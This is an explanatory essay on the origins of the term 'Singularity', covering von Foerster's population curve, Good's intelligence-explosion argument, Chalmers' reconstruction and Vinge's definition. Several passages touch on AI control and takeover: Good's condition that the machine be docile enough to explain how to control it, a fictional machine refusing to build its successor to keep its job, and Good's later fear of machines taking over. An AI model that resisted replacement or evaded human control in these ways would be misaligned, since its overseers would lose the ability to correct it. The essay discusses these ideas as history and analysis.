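# The Singularity as a term: smarter-than-human intelligence and the popular images of utopia and wealth

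## Where the word came from and what it meant in mathematics

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical future point when minds more intelligent than any human exist and the world changes in ways that people cannot foresee. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word that meaning. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* comes from his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. Other people use the word for a steep rise in the pace of technology, whatever its cause. In popular use it can also mean a coming age of gadgets, very long lives and great wealth, without any superhuman mind.

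All of these uses borrow a term from mathematics and physics, and much of the later confusion starts there. The technical term carries two ideas that are easy to mix up: a quantity that becomes infinite on a definite date, and a region that nobody outside can see into.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* describes the mathematical kind as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving physically meaningful results. The simplest case is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0 and has no value at 0 itself. (Mathematicians also use the word for other points where a function misbehaves, such as a sharp corner, but the infinite sort matters here.)

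For history, the interesting case has time on the horizontal axis. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to x. Then x = eᵗ, where e is about 2.718 and t is the time elapsed. This is exponential growth, like that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate. The quantity doubles every 0.69 units of time and becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date.

If x grows at a rate equal to x², then dx/dt = x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − 1, where the −1 comes from the starting value, x = 1 at t = 0. So x = 1/(1 − t), and the denominator is zero at t = 1.

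| Time t | Rate equal to x: eᵗ | Rate equal to x²: 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

This kind of growth reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before: going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter, and going from 4 to 8 takes an eighth. These times add up to exactly 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit of time. Mathematicians call the result a finite-time singularity, and they call the growth hyperbolic, after the shape of its curve. Exponential growth never produces such a singularity, though exponential curves are sometimes offered as evidence for the Singularity, as in the books of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

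The formula still gives values after t = 1, but they are negative (−1 at t = 2), which makes no sense if x counts people or computers. A singularity in a model of a real thing therefore means that the model must fail at or before that date. The equation doesn't show what the real thing will do instead.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a famous worked example in *Science*, titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date, which has just passed, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

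Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then level off because crowding makes life harder for each fly. The paper argued that people differ from such animals because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population may cooperate better against hunger and disease, so each person's net contribution to growth (births minus deaths) may rise with the population. If growth per person is proportional to the population, total growth is proportional to the population squared, which is the second equation above.

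They did not simply assume the square. They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and let the data choose the curve that fitted best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people alive and t is the calendar year. The exponent, 0.99, is within one per cent of the textbook value of 1, and the curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent.

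For 1960, the time remaining is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. The true figure was roughly 3 billion, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. That is a respectable result for such a short formula. But the formula also places the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors pointed this out with evident enjoyment.

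The exact day was also a joke. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The decimal in 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, so the fit supported only a date between 2021 and 2032.

The curve held for a surprisingly long time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. Willms's talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a mathematician's account of the model, puts population ahead of schedule at the halfway mark in 1994.

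The doubling times in *News just in*, by the mathematician Hart (2026), show the break. Population grew from 1 billion to 2 billion in the 121 years to 1926, then doubled again in the 48 years to 1974. On a hyperbolic curve each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so population should have reached 8 billion after roughly 24 more years, in the late 1990s. It took another 48, until 2022. Two equal doublings in a row are characteristic of exponential growth, and growth has slowed further since. The 1960 formula gives about 37 billion people at the start of 2022. The actual population was around 8.3 billion a month before the supposed doomsday, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Hart cites estimates that population will peak near 10.3 billion towards the end of the century and probably decline afterwards.

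The curve went wrong because people had fewer children. By Hart's figures, women now have an average of 2.2 children, down from five in 1960. Gibbs reports Cohen's view that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families. That criticism is fair to the equation but a little unfair to the article, whose last page called for smaller families. Von Foerster and his two co-authors wanted a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and calculated that it would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since halved without any such central control.

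It is harder to settle whether von Foerster meant the forecast seriously. The complex-systems researcher Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with him and remembers its aim as tongue-in-cheek. As Rocha remembers it, von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless and to push people to act before the planet's limits forced a change. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and is less sure. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, never broke character in replies to critics, and never wrote about human population again. Rocha's reading seems better, if only because the article ends with a remedy, which would make no sense if doom were certain. On that reading, von Foerster used the infinity to prove that the trend had to end, but people could still decide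 how.

### The black hole

The other image comes from physics. In the standard theory of gravity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where all of its mass occupies a vanishingly small volume and the pull of gravity nearby rises towards infinity. The event horizon is a boundary some distance from the centre, and nothing inside it can escape, not even light. An observer outside therefore cannot see anything that happens inside.

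In a black hole, the infinity is at the centre, but the horizon is the limit of what an outside observer can see. Writers who say that nobody can see past the Singularity are usually describing a horizon, since their claim requires only an event after which present knowledge stops being a guide, not an infinite quantity. Predicting a finite-time singularity takes a very confident forecast that fixes the whole path up to a date, whereas a horizon is a claim that forecasting fails.

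### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

Two years before the population article, the word appeared in a remark about human history. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend of some 25 years, wrote a long tribute, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed, Ulam wrote, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form people knew.

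The passage is a single sentence in a run of anecdotes about von Neumann's talk and character. It comes between his worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and the jokes. Ulam put von Neumann's words about that worry in quotation marks but used none in the sentence about the singularity, so the wording there is Ulam's. Ulam did not record when the conversation took place or which of the two men thought of the comparison. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as written in haste and still uncorrected, though there was time left for changes.

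Von Neumann's notion of the singularity, as Ulam reported it, does not involve machines that think better than people. The omission is telling because von Neumann had worked on computers, the nervous system and a general theory of automata, and Ulam covered that work a few pages later in the obituary without connecting it to the singularity. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing", since for Vinge the root cause is the creation of something smarter than human.

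Ulam's adjective, "essential", may itself be a term from the theory of complex numbers. The function 1/(1 − t) behaves consistently near t = 1, growing in magnitude as t gets closer. At an *essential* singularity, a function does not approach any value, or even infinity. In every neighbourhood of the point, however small, it comes as close as one likes to every possible value. On the next page Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped expectations about the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Singularities block that technique, so Ulam's phrase can be read fairly literally as the point where extrapolation from the past breaks down, though this may read too much into one word in a friend's obituary.

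Later retellings have been less careful. In *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, the blogger Socrates (2025) presents Ulam's sentence as a warning from von Neumann, attributes to him talk of a "looming event horizon", and adds a "working definition" of the Singularity. Ulam's tribute contains neither the event horizon nor the definition. The conversation Ulam remembered is good evidence that two leading mathematicians of the 1950s thought accelerating technology might end the familiar world, but it is very weak evidence that von Neumann predicted superhuman machines.

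### Four questions to put to the word

With so many meanings in circulation, it helps to ask the same few things of anyone who uses it.

- **What becomes smarter than people?** In Ulam's sentence nothing does, and nothing does in the population article either. For Vinge this is the whole point.
- **What drives the change?** Ulam wrote of technology in general. Von Foerster and colleagues had a specific loop in mind, in which more people cooperate better and so produce still more people. A loop of that kind can be tested against data, and theirs eventually failed the test.
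- **What does the speaker think nobody can foresee?** It might be everything after a certain date, or only the date itself. Some speakers go on to describe life after the Singularity in detail, and they owe an explanation of how they know.
- **Who gains and who loses?** A curve for the whole species has no room for this. In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, read about the doomsday article in *Time* and wrote von Foerster a long letter, which MacEachern found in the archive. She was middle-aged, had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again. Women with a real choice, she told von Foerster, would soon bring the numbers down by themselves.

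## I. J. Good, 1965: the ultraintelligent machine

Most later accounts of the Singularity start from a paragraph that the British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) published in 1965. In it he imagined a machine more intelligent than human beings, an idea absent from both Ulam's sentence and von Foerster's curve.

Good grew up in London, the son of Jewish immigrants, and earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. He went straight to Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, to work under the computing pioneer Alan Turing. According to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*, Turing refused to speak to him after Good napped on the floor during his first night shift. They made up once Good found a way to speed up the attack on the German naval code. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he later became the best user of Colossus,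 an early electronic computer. Around 1959 he spent a few weeks at IBM assessing the Perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that learned to recognise patterns.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is based on talks Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, which he thought the builders of such a machine would need. A small part near the beginning discusses runaway machine intelligence, and there he cited his own earlier versions of the idea from 1951, 1959 and 1962.

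The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that Good never used the term "singularity" for it. Good did know the word, because a statistics book he co-wrote in 1974 has it in the title. There it has a purely mathematical meaning and refers to two hypotheses so different that the right data would let someone choose between them with certainty.

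### The argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest follows in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

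Good's definition guarantees one extra round of improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why in *The Singularity*. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it can design something better than itself. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the improvement will continue, and the argument depends mainly on that. Each new machine has to be a better designer than the last, by enough for the gains to continue.

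A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody that shows the gap in Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same steps as Good's, but a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the human brain can only learn so much.

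Suppose the cleverest person scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 110. The scores of later machines then depend on how much of each gain carries over to the next generation.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
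| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 121.4 | 167 |

If the gains halve each time, no machine ever exceeds 121.4. If they shrink more gently, as on the right, intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. So the explosion can fail even if intelligence has no ceiling. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats Good's paragraph as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or the return a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve intelligence.

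Good gave no figures for this return, though he guessed at the cost of getting started. His chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), in an anthology he edited, began with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but that a small further percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

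By 1965 Good had raised his estimate of how much more an ultraintelligent machine would cost than one with ordinary human intelligence. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this estimate or the earlier one.

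In the 1962 chapter, Good allowed that machines might never match gifted people, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive advance would lie in breeding men and women of greater genius. This is an early form of what people now call intelligence amplification, or making people themselves smarter. A limit on machine intelligence slightly above the best human minds would damage his argument just as much, because the first ultraintelligent machine could then exist without an intelligence explosion following it.

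### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which part was wrong. He used three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version runs:

1. There will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
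2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers argued that human-level AI is achievable because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Going from AI to AI+, or AI that is smarter than humans, requires a method that can be improved. Almost every program meets this requirement. Sexual reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies.

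The last step, to AI++, is Good's loop. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The table above illustrates this in the column where every gain is 10 per cent.

Good had already come across one of the defeaters in a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers took the problem more seriously and thought that a lack of motivation, in people or in machines, was the obstacle most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

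Chalmers also distinguished two ideas that are often confused: an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent than the last, and a speed explosion, in which each generation only thinks faster. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the speed explosion in 1985. If designers need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, in the same pattern as 1/(1 − t), so the speed explosion is mathematically a true finite-time singularity. Chalmers noted that the laws of physics would stop it at some point.

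A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Chalmers also combined them in an example where each round doubles the machine's speed and raises its intelligence by 10 per cent. After ten rounds, about a day and a half before the four years are up, the machine is 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

### Do the gains shrink?

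Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the objections about intelligence itself, and the halving gains in the table are his own example. He replied that the returns might well grow, because small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design: Turing came up with the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Even if intelligence leveled off, a modest gain in it combined with a huge gain in speed would still have some of the same effects. In a later response to critics, he imagined a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

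The point about speed is stronger than the comparison with Turing, because that comparison covers only a single step and the loop depends on repeated steps.

One of those critics, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether such a generation will always be possible, as Chalmers conceded. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole case might largely depend on it.

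David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenged the growth assumptions. His main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its regular doublings only by adding far more people and money. Better hardware may also produce smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's article cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding. Thorstad uses von Foerster's population curve as an example of extending a trend too far.

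These figures are a serious challenge to anyone who, like Good, calls the explosion unquestionable. But they come from research by humans, whose intelligence stayed much the same throughout. In Good's loop the researchers improve too, so the explosion depends on whether they improve faster than the problems get harder. Nobody could measure that in 1965, but companies whose AI systems now do part of the research on their successors can begin to measure it.

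### The missing half of the sentence

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but he attached a condition: it had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people, including Chalmers, end the quotation before this condition, as does organism.earth's popular collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Barrat, who restores the missing words, takes them to mean that Good didn't expect people to know how to control such a machine, so they would have to ask it. This is a rather odd safeguard, because it works only if the machine is already obedient and truthful when they ask. It might be more useful for controlling later machines.

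A few years earlier, Good had given more responsibility to the designers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion would lead either to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. By 1962 he also wanted only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

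According to Virginia Tech, where he taught from 1967, Good later advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 disobeys its crew.

### The forecast

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. Neither prediction came true. This counts against his judgment of timing and cost, but not against the four steps, which assume the machine already exists.

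He was much better on the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel, that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and would be very good with language. That is a fair description of today's leading AI systems. (He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which turned out to be unnecessary.)

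Good said little about life after the ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use, because other machines would create them. This is close to the idea of a horizon. Vernor Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that brought the word "singularity" into wider circulation.

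### A million Keyneses

An ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive, so Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. He measured its value against that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world C. F. Carter had estimated at £100,000 million or more. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine must by definition be worth far more, and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £100,000 trillion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

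In the middle of the calculation, Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might be worth either a megakeynes or minus a megakeynes. He counted a good chance that the human race would survive indefinitely as a benefit, and the possibility that it would become redundant as a harm.

Good's founding text treats a change in wealth as a possible consequence of ultraintelligence, one that could be a gain or a loss, but does not make wealth part of the definition. A machine that surpassed everyone and then ruined them would still be ultraintelligent. Barrat blurs this distinction when he explains the "last invention" by saying that machines would meet all of man's needs, since Good's sentence is only about inventing.

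The popular images of utopia and wealth have some roots in Good's writing. In 1959 he expected that people would no longer need to work. In 1962 he expected machines to eliminate disease, but he listed the resulting overpopulation as a problem, along with unemployment caused by efficient robots. He wrote that the machines would have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence had created. He didn't say who would own the robots or collect the profits.

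Chalmers, too, listed an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the dangers. He warned that an explosion in one ability increases others only if they are connected to it. He found such a connection more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

Good later became more pessimistic about the ultraintelligent machine. His 1965 paper had opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one soon. In 1998, when he received an award for computer pioneers, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled the paper's opening line as his words from the Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He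 thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

This was probably a smaller change than the U-turn Barrat calls it, since Good had mentioned extermination as early as 1959. He had only come to think it more likely, and the evidence even for that is one unpublished note. His view of international rivalry had changed more, because in 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle the matter between themselves. Virginia Tech reissued Good's paper in 2005, seven years after the note, with its original opening line.

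## Vernor Vinge, 1983 to 1993: the Singularity as superhuman intelligence

Vinge gave the name "Singularity" to the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good had described. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge traced the name to a scientific panel in 1982, where it occurred to him that the world would become very different soon after anyone built a mind equal to a human one. People would no longer supply the creative impetus, so what came next would be "in some sense unknowable". The panel was probably at AAAI-82, that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, because in a September 1998 message to a mailing list Vinge recalled a remark from an audience there.

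The *Omni* article, about 900 words long, followed in January 1983. Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist. He wrote that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

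The black-hole comparison has caused trouble ever since, because Vinge pointed to the black hole's centre, but the impenetrability he wanted belongs to the event horizon. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). One critic, Peter McCluskey, suggested calling it "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that "singularity" had a serious weakness, because it implies that something becomes infinite, and he had never meant that. He had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. So no growth curve, exponential or hyperbolic, can establish a Singularity in his sense.

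### The paper for NASA

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. The abstract predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. He listed four ways it might happen:

- Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
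- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is an AI project in the usual sense, and it was not among the four possibilities Vinge ranked in his 1998 message. He ranked first a very sudden transition that would start in fine-grained networks of small devices, and second no Singularity at all. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a "Metaman" scenario, in which people and their machines gradually become one large organism. However, he called betting on any of this "really foolish".

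Vinge took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence that it would arrive. Having several routes justifies more confidence only if they can fail independently, and by his own account the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes he wrote in 2003, adds that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore have set back all four.

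Vinge based his date on the same hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Others were less sure about the hardware. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the brain was at most a thousand times more powerful than the largest computers, while another suspected it was as much as ten billion times more powerful. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 15 years and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 50.

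Vinge repeated his range, which ends four years from now, in the 2003 notes. In notes for a talk at an AI conference in July 2010, he told friends who asked that the Singularity was still on schedule (Vinge, 2010).

### Animals, people and fast dogs

Vinge argued for a break with the past by comparing how fast animals, people and machines can solve problems. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation in the real world. People can model the world in their heads and ask "what if" without acting, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the lower animals. As in Good's loop, they could also use that speed to create still more intelligent minds.

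Taken literally, this is an argument about speed. It supports the claim that change would come too fast to follow, but it doesn't show that people would fail to understand the results if they had time to study them.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which would probably not reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

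The unpredictability claim depends on strong superhumanity. A chimpanzee couldn't understand a mortgage even with more time, and Vinge thought people would be similarly unable to understand the new minds. But he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and he had no example of it above the human level. He said he had only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event.

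### "A glut of technical riches"

Vinge quoted Ulam's recollection of von Neumann and noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He then added, in brackets, the paper's most important remark, at least for the later history of the word: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

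Vinge's definition rules out the popular reading of the Singularity as utopia and wealth. If a world had household robots, cheap energy, cures for most diseases and riches for everyone, but no mind better than the best human ones, the Singularity would not have happened there by his test.

Vinge referred his readers to Gunther Stent's book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969) for the riches, and later in the paper he described a future much like Stent's. In that future, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate its design. Digital signal processing is impressive, but nothing ever wakes up. Vinge wrote that people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. Stent himself had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would break his projections.

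Vinge therefore saw a future of splendid gadgets as what we get if the Singularity doesn't happen. He still held this view in 1998, when he agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) would not produce a Singularity without superintelligence. Vinge thought that without it, the tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off.

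He gave the failure a whole lecture in Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. It is 2040, and nerds in old people's homes are wandering around asking where the Singularity is. Software projects have failed so badly that demand for better hardware has dried up. People have extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment, "but nothing transcendental", and huge databases that nobody can properly use. Vinge called the early part of this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and followed it with three possible sequels:

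- **A Return to MADness.** Nations go back to the nuclear stand-off of mutually assured destruction. In the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a summary of the lecture, one "bad afternoon" sends humanity back to the Stone Age and then to gradual extinction.
- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully, to around three billion in the foundation's account, and everyone has a high standard of living.
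- **The Wheel of Time.** Civilisation collapses and recovers again and again. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age.

Universal prosperity turns up here by name, in a world without superhuman minds. Ordinary computing could also bring much of it before any Singularity. In Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he credits cheap embedded chips with making most classical goods "as cheap as dirt" and opening the way to a standard of living far above the past. (He said this while warning that a civilisation so dependent on chips could collapse if they failed.)

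In his 2003 notes, Vinge named the failure to manage complex software as the strongest argument against the Singularity. He summed it up in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware power produces only linear improvement in software. The later finding by Thompson and colleagues about hardware fits this law.

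In 1998 Vinge also suggested judging whether the Singularity was coming by how programmers built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they went on engineering them step by step, but thought the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to biological methods that gave up some predictability. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so on this point the sign he linked to the Singularity has appeared.

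### The wishes in the same paper

The popular images have some basis in the 1993 paper. Near the end, Vinge asked what people would want if their most extravagant hopes could be met. In his answer, humans would become their own successors and immortality would be achievable. Those who chose to stay unaltered might be treated benignly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Earlier in the paper, he described a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream, but he didn't expect anyone to build such a servant and keep it safe.

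In his 1998 replies, Vinge went further and recalled a suggestion that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the Singularity. But he acknowledged that another critic, the physicist Michael Nielsen, had found good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain.

Even the best case worried Vinge, who argued that a mind that stays the same size can't really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. If it grows instead, it eventually has little in common with the person who wanted to live. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, reproduces an interview for *Wired* from about 1995 in which Vinge compared the self to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns the water in a bathtub blue, and some blue remains in a swimming pool, but eventually it is a thimbleful of dye in the Atlantic.

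Vinge kept these hopes about what might follow the Singularity separate from the meaning of the word. In the same interview he called his vision "very narrow": machines as smart as humans, then soon afterwards machines smarter than any human, "And that's it."

Elsewhere in the 1993 paper, Vinge described the "essence" of the Singularity as the intellectual runaway. This differs from his bracketed remark about superhuman intelligence, because superhuman minds would exist without a runaway if the gains shrank from one machine to the next. The bracketed remark is the better guide to what he meant, because he wrote it to distinguish his use of the word from von Neumann's, and because he again made superhuman intelligence the starting point in 1998.

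### Unemployment as a symptom

Vinge expected economic trouble before the Singularity. He wrote that as it approached, automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs, and old predictions of true technological unemployment would prove correct. Truly productive work, he wrote, was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

He introduced this passage as a list of "symptoms", and the other symptoms are very different. Writers and comic-book artists would struggle to invent anything spectacular. Radical ideas would spread faster. Early in his career they had taken decades to sink in, and by 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

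Mass unemployment may be a symptom of the Singularity, but it can also have other causes. If machines no cleverer than people caused it, that would not be a Singularity in Vinge's sense. The Singularity could also happen without mass unemployment beforehand, since Vinge thought it might arrive too abruptly for anyone to notice a warning.

The wording also changed, from "we are seeing" these predictions come true in the symposium version to "we will see" in the text reprinted in 2013. The later wording is safer, because Vinge's evidence in 1993 was that mathematics programs and computer-aided design had relieved people of drudgery, which did not show that they had put people out of work. In 1998 he set a stricter test, under which the unemployment would have to be persistent and more than a shift of jobs into new sectors.

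In this passage, "elite" means the people whose work is still productive. Vinge did not write there that they would own the machines or become rich, or that everyone else would be poor. He discussed money more directly in 1998, when he said that arguments about economic return would have to consider "just who (or what)" was getting the return. He also imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains.

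### How bad it could be

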